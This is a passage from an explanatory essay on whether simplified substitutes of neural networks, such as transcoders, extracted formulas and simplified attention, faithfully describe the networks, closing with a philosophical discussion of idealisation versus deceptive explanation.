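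A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the right values of $e$, $f$, $g$, $h$ and $i$ directly. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also matched the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original network does.

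Ablation separates the two accounts. Set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero just before the second layer reads them:

| For a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | Original | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values (e, f, g, h) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Final value i | 1 | 1 |
| Final value i after the ablation | 0 | 1 |

In the original network, the second neuron receives no input and the answer changes to false. The transcoder predicts no change, because the lookup feature has already written the answer.

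The transcoder's sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. The penalty for a feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. If writing to one layer has a length of 1, two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2, but a single feature that writes to both has a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. The actual penalty levels off for large values, so extra writing adds even less to it. The team suggests penalising each layer a feature writes to separately, so that the shortcut would also have a penalty of 2. They hadn't tested this, and a reader who tried it on a newer language model saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

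### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

In GPT-2 small, the team found a pattern that the shortcut would produce. Their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. When they trained ordinary transcoders for all the layers in the same way, the number of active features stayed about level across layers, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect the model's activations.

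They also traced predictions in Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the support for the top prediction came from features in the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the model when they used ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks which country goes with Copenhagen. In ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder didn't show this mutual reinforcement.

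A short path can be accurate, because sometimes several layers in a row merely strengthen the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues designed cross-layer transcoders partly to merge such repetition into one step. But a feature that persists through ten layers can look just like a shortcut that skips ten layers of computation.

In the most detailed example, Gemma 2 continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a standard software licence with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had one group of features for words about selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. When the team suppressed the verb features in Gemma 2, the model predicted "selling" instead. The same features affected verb forms in a licence the team had made up, so they can't just reflect memorisation of the standard one. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its account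 made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

The suppression result is good evidence that the cross-layer account leaves something out. The other evidence is weaker. Nobody knows the correct circuit in Gemma 2, and the team concedes that the ordinary transcoders may have invented intermediate steps that the model doesn't use. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma 2 also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast. A lookup table is a natural solution for 16 inputs but quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows.

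### Is faithfulness more than correct predictions?

When the team posted the work online, a commenter wanted to see the Boolean transcoder give wrong answers on new inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The commenter thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about what the model would do on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, as with the clock and pizza networks, which both add perfectly.

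The Boolean network shows how hard it can be to find a revealing input. Suppose that someone replaces its second step with a one-step formula that has one term for each true combination:

$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3). \end{aligned}$$

This formula agrees with the original on all 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1. Within that range, if a and b differ by at least 1, and so do c and d, both methods return the sum of the two differences minus 3, or zero if that is negative. If either difference is smaller than 1, both return zero. They can disagree outside that range. With a = 2.5, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, the original gives 1.5 and the formula gives 1. The trained transcoder needn't follow this formula exactly, so the commenter's test might have exposed a disagreement sooner.

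The ablation, by contrast, exposes the formula on any one of the four true inputs. The commenter is right that we should judge an account by its predictions, but these should include what happens when someone removes or edits a part of the model. With that addition, much of the disagreement disappears. The rest concerns cases where no feasible intervention could distinguish two methods, and it is hard to see what a researcher would lose there by choosing the wrong one.

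### Replacing one step at a time

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of tests for whether an account has the right intermediate steps. They divide the network and the account into the same number of steps. Because the network works with long lists of numbers and the account with readable terms, they also need a translation in each direction. An account then has to pass four tests, or axioms, on nearly all inputs:

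- **Prefix equivalence.** Run the network and the account separately up to a given step. Their states should agree after translation.
- **Component equivalence.** Start a single step of the account from the network's own state. It should produce the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Replace everything in the network up to a given step with the account. The final answer should stay the same.
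- **Component replaceability.** Replace only one step. Again, the final answer should stay the same.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and up to five variables. The network classifies 99.76% of test formulas correctly. In their account, the first block parses the clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is strongly active.

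They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron turns on if at least one assignment from its own list satisfies the formula. In the complex version, a decision tree predicts each neuron, because some assignments actually make certain neurons less active. These are the error rates, given as upper confidence limits:

| Test | Simple version | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
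| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Preserving the network's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version is clearly worse at describing the neurons but better at reproducing the network's answers. A likely reason is that it solves the task almost perfectly. A program that judged every formula correctly would disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, which is about 0.24% of the time. The simple version disagrees about as often, 0.29% of the time, so its close match with the network could come almost entirely from judging formulas correctly.

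Both versions also needed a boost in activation to work inside the network. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when they put the account's states back into the network. Without this boost, the simple version changed 13.5% of the final answers and the decision trees changed 24.9%. Swaroop's rebuilt networks had a similar advantage, because the extraction strengthened waves that were faint in the original.

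The modular-addition account passed all four tests when Palumbo and colleagues treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead compared the numbers rounded to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input. Later work also disputes this step, in which the network is supposed to add the angles. The stricter comparison may penalise differences that don't affect the answer, but the looser one can't detect a wrong description of the numbers.

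The translations can also hide a wrong account. Suppose a network computes 1/x at some step but, according to the account, only stores x. A translation that can do arithmetic can convert one into the other, so the account passes. Palumbo and colleagues suggest allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, which can't convert between x and 1/x.

### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the original model's weight matrices into simple parts instead of fitting a new kind of layer. These parts have the same form as the components that LASER removes, but there can be many more of them than a matrix has singular values, and they are trained for their effect on the model's final predictions. A separate network estimates which parts matter for each word of a text.

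Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd example to show that matching the original's outputs is not enough here either. For every text in the training data, one could invent a new set of weights that gives the original's output, and declare that only this set matters for that text. The outputs would match perfectly, but the result would be a giant lookup table, which one could build without looking inside the model.

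To rule this out, they require that the parts judged unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this requirement because the weights invented for other texts would change the output if left in. Nobody can test every combination, so during training they try random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one word. The last column below gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss as the substitute.

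| Parts kept | Loss | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

No version outperforms the original, and small differences in loss correspond to large differences in ability. A model with only the important parts predicts text about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through training. Under standard training, it still traded off sparsity against loss better than transcoders did on the same model. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods for the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

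The decomposition does much worse against a search for damaging combinations of parts. The KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore have a very large effect on the predictions.

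Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but think requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Because of superposition, even circuits that an input doesn't use produce a little random interference. A search can find the rare combination in which these small effects add up and change the output, and an account that most researchers would consider correct would then fail the test. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations and edits that researchers are likely to make.

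That is a sensible standard for someone who knows in advance which edits they will make, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure after 320 steps comes from harmless interference and how much from parts that the method wrongly marks as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that the apparently inactive circuits contribute slightly to the output. They call a description without them "mostly" faithful, and would usually accept it because it is far shorter and nearly always gives the same predictions.

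## Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test a substitute on inputs like those they used to build it. On other inputs, called *out of distribution*, the substitute may behave quite differently from the original, and it can do better or worse. Omlin and Giles's automata did better than the original networks on very long strings. The two cases below show both outcomes.

### A formula for dark matter

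Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network on a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. For each halo, the network had to predict the *overdensity* δ, the amount by which the local density exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. They then turned the network into a formula in four steps:

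1. They used a *graph network*, which has two learned parts. The first takes a pair of nearby halos and outputs a message of 100 numbers. The network adds up all the messages for a halo, and the second part turns the total and the halo's own properties into a prediction.
2. During training, they penalised large messages. In the trained network, only one of the 100 numbers still varied noticeably.
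3. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each part and fitted a formula to each by *symbolic regression*. This is a search in which a program repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas, keeping those that are short and accurate.
4. They joined the two formulas and refitted the constants to the simulation data.

The network makes the search feasible by allowing a separate search for each part's formula. If each part has a billion candidates, this means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

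For a halo with mass $M$, the result was

$$\delta \approx a + \frac{S}{b + cM}, \qquad S = \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \frac{d + m}{k + (q\,r)^{p}}.$$

The sum $S$ has one term for each neighbouring halo, where $m$ is the neighbour's mass and $r$ is its distance. The other letters are fitted constants. Because the exponent $p$ is about 20, a neighbour has nearly full weight up to a certain distance and almost none beyond it. An older, hand-designed formula also sums the mass within a fixed distance, but its average error was 0.121, compared with 0.088 for the new formula.

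To test generalisation, Cranmer and colleagues repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos, those with δ above 1. They got a formula of the same form, fitted its constants to the remaining halos, and tested both the formula and the new network on the dense ones. The first two rows give their average absolute errors. The other rows give the lower and upper limits on the average difference between their predictions. These limits come from the distance argument behind the agreement bound and equal the difference between the two errors and their sum.

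| | Training halos | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network's error | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula's error | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |
| Least possible difference between them | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Greatest possible difference between them | 0.145 | 0.231 |

The network's error more than doubled on the dense halos, while the formula's rose by only 10%. Part of the network's advantage on the other halos may be overfitting, since it had trained on them. The formula described dark matter very well, but it appears to have described the network less well on the dense halos than on the others. These errors establish only a minimum difference between the formula's predictions and the network's, and that minimum is three times larger on the dense halos. Anyone who used the formula to predict the network's mistakes would have missed many of them.

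### The network or the physics?

The formula may still describe what the network does with ordinary halos. Cranmer and colleagues note that networks like theirs typically build a curve out of straight pieces and continue in a straight line beyond the training data. Such a network could follow the formula within the training range and diverge from it outside. But the published errors don't show how closely the network follows the formula anywhere, and refitting the constants to the simulation may have moved the formula away from the network. The formula before refitting would be a better candidate for an explanation. Comparing it with each part of the network separately, on dense halos, would show where the two differ.

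Their experiments with simpler systems provide better evidence about networks' internal workings, because they knew the true law in those systems. For particles in three dimensions with a force proportional to 1/r, networks trained with and without the penalty on messages predicted accelerations about equally well, with test losses of 0.055 and 0.051. With the penalty, the true force explained essentially all the variation in the main message numbers, and symbolic regression recovered the law. Without the penalty, the force explained none of that variation and symbolic regression failed, even though the same law governed the particles.

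A correct law can also match a network's predictions almost perfectly without being what the network learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so Newton's laws, which generated the data, would have been a high-fidelity substitute. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational forces and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time. Fine-tuning changed both the task and the weights, so this is indirect evidence about how the transformer predicts orbits, but it makes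 it unlikely that the transformer was simply calculating with Newton's laws.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, report another case in which formulas generalised better than the network they were fitted to. They trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, where small errors grow quickly. On that trajectory, the network did better than formulas fitted to its central part, but the formulas did much better on average over 200 others. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that worked only for the first trajectory. If so, the formulas leave out rules that an explanation of the network should include.

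They also fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and here the formulas kept the errors. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the search selected

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

The correct formula, $x_0x_1$, was among the candidates, but the selection rule ranked a version with an extra sine term higher. That ranking is right for explaining Llama, though it is hard to believe that Llama computes this sine. The term would be more convincing if it predicted Llama's errors on numbers outside the fitted sample.

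### Simplified attention

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found substitutes that mostly generalised worse than the original. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The original models did this perfectly on new sequences with familiar structures, nearly perfectly on unfamiliar structures, and with about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting.

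To close the right bracket, the second layer's attention head has to find the most recent one still open. It does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the *query*, with a similar list for each earlier position, the *key*. The better the match, the more attention the earlier position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the strongest directions in the queries and keys, using the same kind of low-rank approximation as LASER but applied to activations.
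- **Clusters.** They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as Omlin and Giles replaced network states with boxes.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the best match.

They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified models gave nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar structures but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. With eight dimensions, the simplified models still failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the originals succeeded.

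The strong directions mainly captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. If training sequences had at most two levels, choosing the last opening bracket whose depth has the right parity would always give the correct match. In the three-level sequence "([{}]", the next closing bracket should match "(" at depth 1, but the parity rule would choose "{" at depth 3, the last opening bracket at an odd depth. The finer information that separates depths 1 and 3 may vary too little in ordinary sequences for the simplification to keep it.

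One-hot attention differed from the original in the other direction. It was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting and matched the original closely elsewhere. On deeper nesting, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but also attended to others. For example, if "(" gets 40% of the attention and three "[" brackets get 20% each, the wrong type gets 60% in total. One-hot attention attends only to the "(", so it leaves out the cause of the original's error.

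Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The largest gap they describe between Java and the other languages was for words that had already appeared in the code. When one head that appears to help copy such words was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Gaps were smaller for spaces and common keywords, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the right bracket.

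These percentages include only characters that the original predicted correctly, so the substitute could not outperform the original, as in Ameisen and colleagues' test. For characters that the original got wrong, Friedman and colleagues found lower agreement overall, though the gap between languages was generally smaller.

Using unfamiliar inputs to choose the directions might help. But someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour in new situations often doesn't have examples of them, and the simplified model could still lose features that vary little.

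### Inputs that separate the candidates

Adding unfamiliar inputs to a test may not be enough to distinguish between two candidate explanations, because they can agree on most of those inputs too. Suppose they give the same yes-or-no answer on 99% of inputs, and one of them matches the network exactly. The other will have a fidelity of about 99% on a random sample, but zero on the inputs where the two disagree. A useful test therefore selects those inputs and measures which candidate matches the network, whether or not the network is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general form of this idea. It treats an explanation as a substitute used to answer a chosen set of questions about a network, including questions about interventions, so the explanation's error depends on which questions researchers choose.

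Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built such a test for 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. In the training data, each string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify these strings correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

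All the models had at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the test strings some followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. For a network that counts, a substitute that checks nesting would have almost perfect fidelity on ordinary strings and none on the test strings. If the intended task was to recognise proper nesting, the substitute would also be right every time the network was wrong.

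A third group, one-layer models trained without weight decay, followed neither rule and accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, where it would be only 75% accurate, so an explanation based on their ordinary behaviour wouldn't have included it. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

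A model's attention on ordinary strings often predicted which rule the model would follow. Models with heads that tracked violations of nesting usually followed the nesting rule. Yet in models with one common type of these heads, removing the attention patterns made the models follow the nesting rule *more* often, so the patterns were a useful sign of the rule but not the mechanism behind it.

Ablation on ordinary strings also poorly predicted what the patterns did elsewhere. It lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and test strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. This supports the commenter on the transcoder work who asked for tests on new inputs, and it means researchers should repeat interventions on those inputs too. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models with known candidate rules, which is rarely possible with large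 language models.

### A separating test in larger models

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters to separate three possible mechanisms for answering a question such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and the things they love. Earlier work on short lists suggested that models find the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered that a model might look up the name in the question (*lexical*) or follow a pointer to the answer itself (*reflexive*). If they work without error, all three mechanisms give the right answer to every ordinary question.

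To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied its activations at the last word from the second run into the first:

- **First prompt:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second prompt:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

| If the copied activations contain | The first run should now answer |
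|---|---|
| A position: second in the list | jam |
| A name: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

A model might also answer "pie" because the activations already contained the finished answer. To check, the researchers used second prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the first. At the layer they were studying, the model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the activations held a pointer to a word missing from the first prompt. The model did answer "cod" at the next layer.

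With lists of 20 items, models relied mainly on position near the beginning and end. In the middle, position became blurred, often leading to a nearby item, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a simple formula and compared its predictions with those of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. These are similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged over questions about the first, second and third item in each group:

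| Account | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with blurred position | 0.95 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Name only | 0.29 |

Exact position scores lower than giving every item equal probability, partly because it gives no probability to neighbouring items. Blurred position is a fairer comparison. It scores 0.76, so adding the other two mechanisms still improves the account a good deal. Looking up the name would answer every ordinary question correctly, but it is the worst account of this model. The scores compare averages over many interventions, and averaging could hide disagreements on individual prompts, as it did for circuits.

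The balance between the mechanisms also changed when the researchers put filler sentences between the items. It stayed fairly stable at first, but by about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and position had become almost useless for most of the first half of the list. Weights fitted to short prompts would therefore be inaccurate for the same model reading a long document, even though the three mechanisms were the right ones to look for.

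## Whether leaving out errors is legitimate idealisation

A substitute can be right every time and still describe the network badly, as name lookup did for Gemma 2. On the other hand, scientists often value explanations that leave out the messier parts of what they describe. Physics teachers calculate how blocks slide down planes without friction, although no such plane exists. Someone who wants to defend a substitute that outperforms its network can appeal to this practice and argue as follows:

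1. Every explanation leaves something out.
2. Some parts of a network only cause errors.
3. An account that leaves out those parts will do the task better than the network does.
4. So a better score does not by itself count against an explanation.

The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't count the better score in the substitute's favour. Even so, the defender still has to show that an explanation may omit the parts that cause errors. This doesn't follow from the fact that every explanation leaves something out.

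### What scientists may leave out

In philosophy, an *idealisation* is a deliberate departure from the facts, made to simplify or clarify an account. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines it as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises Weisberg's three kinds.

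*Galilean* idealisation makes a problem easier to calculate. A block on a plane tilted at an angle $\theta$ accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures friction. At 30 degrees, with $\mu$ at 0.1, this comes to about 4.1 metres per second squared. Without friction it would be 4.9. The name refers to Galileo, who wanted to study falling without any resistance, had to use the least resistance he could find, and assumed that the difference was small. Idealisations of this kind are temporary, and scientists should remove them once they can handle the full problem.

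*Minimalist* idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to what the scientist wants to explain. The usual example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas and treats its particles as if they never interacted. In a thin, hot gas, the interactions hardly affect the pressure. Leaving them out makes this clear, so scientists have a reason to do so even when they can calculate them.

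*Multiple-models* idealisation uses several models that contradict one another, because no single model can do everything. The US National Weather Service, for example, gets its most accurate forecasts by using three inaccurate models.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further than most in regarding helpful falsehoods as a permanent part of scientific understanding, rather than a defect that better science will remove.

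The defence of the better-performing substitute works best if the omission is minimalist, meaning that the part left out makes no difference to what researchers want to explain. If they left it out only because it was hard to describe, the omission would be Galilean, and they would need to give a fuller account later. A part that only causes errors makes no difference to why the network gets some inputs right, but it may be the whole reason it gets others wrong. The missing premise is therefore true for explanations of a network's successes but false for explanations of all its outputs.

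The comparison with physics is also limited because the frictionless plane is no precedent for a substitute that outperforms the network. The only standard for the frictionless formula is how the block actually moves, and by that standard it is less accurate than the full formula. A substitute can outperform a network only because researchers score both against a separate standard, the correct answers.

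### Competence and performance

Linguistics offers a closer parallel. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says and understands on a particular occasion. A grammar describes competence and leaves out slips of the tongue, distraction and the limits of memory.

Most people can't at first follow the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." But English allows "the rat the cat bit" for a rat that a cat bit, and applying the same rule again to say that a dog chased the cat produces the longer sentence. A grammar that contains the rule accepts both. It does better than the speakers it describes, but many linguists would still call it an account of what those speakers know. Similarly, one could say that a better-performing substitute describes a network's competence and leaves out mere failures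 of performance.

However, linguists have reasons for crediting speakers with the rule that don't depend on how well the grammar does. Given time and a pencil, people can work out which animal did what, and they often correct their own slips. Linguists also derive the rule from how speakers themselves use the language. A child who says "goed" instead of "went" has learned to add "-ed" and applies that rule to a verb that adults treat as an exception. "Goed" is an error by adult standards but part of the child's competence, so a grammar of adult English would misdescribe the child, even though it would be right more often by those standards. Researchers count a network's errors against an answer key that comes from outside the network, so any of those errors could also be part of the network's competence.

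The competence may also be missing altogether. Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture. The rules of arithmetic would have outperformed Hans as a substitute, but anyone who dismissed his failures as slips would have discarded the evidence of how he produced his answers.

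A claim about competence needs independent evidence that the competence belongs to the original network. A high score for the substitute isn't enough, since the networks that Swaroop built without any training also scored highly. Sometimes there is better evidence. In the modular-addition network, training later removed much of what the formula leaves out, and the networks that Doshi and colleagues studied could still add after losing their memorising neurons.

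A substitute can still be useful without independent evidence. Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's list needs a fourth kind of idealisation, for models that don't aim to represent any real system accurately. Their example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals compete for a resource. "Hawks" fight until they are injured or the opponent retreats. "Doves" only display, and retreat if attacked. If winning the resource adds 2 to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts 4, hawks and doves do equally well when each makes up half of the population. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so it can't establish why any real species holds back in fights, but it does show that natural selection acting on individuals *could* produce restraint. Rohwer and Rice call such a model explanatory, but not an explanation. That seems a fair description of a substitute that solves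 the task but has no established link to the network's workings, since it shows one way a network could do the task.

### Telling idealisation from deception

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks when the distortions in explanations of AI systems are successful idealisations and when they are deceptive. One example is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to roads, and the assumption later had to be dropped.

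The ideal gas law is false too, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the nitrogen model. Sullivan proposes that an idealisation succeeds if it meets the conditions at four stages and the stages fit together:

| Stage | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The purpose of the explanation is appropriate for the context in which people will use it. |
| Idealisation practice | The practice is well grounded and justified in the specific field, and it fits the purpose. |
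| Ideals and rules | The rules adequately reflect the ideals, and the method satisfies the rule by passing an experimental test. |
| User-facing explanation | The explanation that users receive fits the purpose, and users acknowledge its limited scope. |

The *practice* is the kind of idealisation, such as minimalist idealisation. The *ideals* are the values behind it, such as simplicity, and the *rules* turn those values into something researchers can test. The idealisation fails if any of these stages falls short or if they don't fit together.

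Sullivan considers three possible rules for minimalist idealisation. Let $b(x)$ be the original's decision on an input $x$, and $e(x)$ the explanation's. Let $X$ be all the features of an input, and $I_e$ the ones that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{map:}\quad & b(x) = e(x) \ \text{ for every } x,\\
\text{elimination:}\quad & b(X - Y) = b(X) \ \text{ for every } Y \subset I_e,\\
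\text{prob:}\quad & P(\text{rule}(x)) > t \ \text{ for every } x.
\end{aligned}$$

Map requires the explanation and the original to agree on every input. Elimination requires the original to give the same decision after researchers remove any of the supposedly irrelevant features. Prob relaxes either rule so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

A substitute that is more accurate than its original can't satisfy the map condition, though it may satisfy the relaxed version if the difference is small. The elimination test is more useful here. Sullivan states it for input features, but researchers can also apply it to parts of a network. Removing a part that only causes errors doesn't change the original's correct decisions, so the omission passes the test for those decisions. It fails for the errors that the part causes, because removing the part changes them.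 Since researchers can apply the test to each decision separately, the same omission can be legitimate in explaining one decision but not another.

The requirement to pass a test also separates Sullivan from the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued in 2022 that some existing methods produce minimalist idealisations. One of them is LIME, which approximates a network's behaviour near a single decision with a simple linear model. For instance, it might identify high debt as the main reason a network recommended refusing a loan. Fleisher reasoned that such methods simplify, identify the factors that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Sullivan replies that this shows what the methods are meant to do, not whether they succeed. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers have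 hidden the feature that mattered most to a classifier from LIME's explanations.

### Objections and replies

Rudin says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that isn't completely faithful to the original has to misdescribe it somewhere. Defenders of such explanations can accept this and point out that the ideal gas law is wrong about every real gas, which is a good answer to the claim that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation. But Rudin also recommends using interpretable models instead of black boxes, and this advice is most persuasive when the interpretable substitute is more accurate, because there is then little reason to keep the original. If a bank or hospital switches to the substitute, the original will make no more decisions that need explaining, although people may still want explanations of its past ones.

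Users will often ask about a mistake, and then they need the part that the substitute leaves out. This supports Zhou's rejection of rules that are more accurate than the network they are meant to explain. Defenders of substitutes can reply that one explanation doesn't have to serve every purpose, and that researchers can describe the errors separately. Sullivan similarly suggests using several explanation methods together as a multiple-models idealisation. But someone then has to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and users may find several at once confusing.

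The reply also depends on users knowing which explanation they have. A person who receives only the improved substitute and takes it for a complete explanation will be misled, even if nobody intended it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice.

A harder objection to answer is that "noise" may just be a label for whatever an account has missed. The heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 small looked harmful in one task but turned out to be useful in ordinary text. Defenders will say that the label can be tested. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common test, which is to remove a false assumption or replace it with a correct one and check that the model's predictions hardly change. But an omission that clearly raises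 a substitute's score has changed its predictions, so it fails this test if every input counts. Defenders therefore have to restrict the test to inputs that the original gets right. Leaving out the copy-suppression heads would fail even this restricted test, because it makes the model more confident in answers that were already correct.

Philosophers disagree about how far scientists must be able to undo an idealisation before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard philosophical account is itself too idealised, and they use examples from physics to defend less demanding procedures. Interpretability researchers need this leniency less than physicists do, because they have the complete original network and can put the omitted part back at any time.

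Šekrst and Geld object that such an account primarily explains the substitute, and this objection applies even if the omission is harmless. They compare replacement models to the model organisms that biologists study in place of other species. In both cases, researchers study one thing to draw conclusions about another because the two are similar, but they seldom test the similarity. Defenders can reply that biologists have learned a great deal this way, and that interpretability researchers can check the substitute's predictions by intervening on the original. This reply is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the explanation comes from the interventions and not from the substitute's score.

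Šekrst and Geld propose conditions for checking explanations that a language model writes about activations, and these conditions suit substitutes too. The check must be able to refute the explanation, and the explanation should get credit in proportion to how many of its predictions about interventions are correct. They also want the standard of proof to rise with the harm that acting on a wrong explanation would cause.

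### A loan model with a rare error

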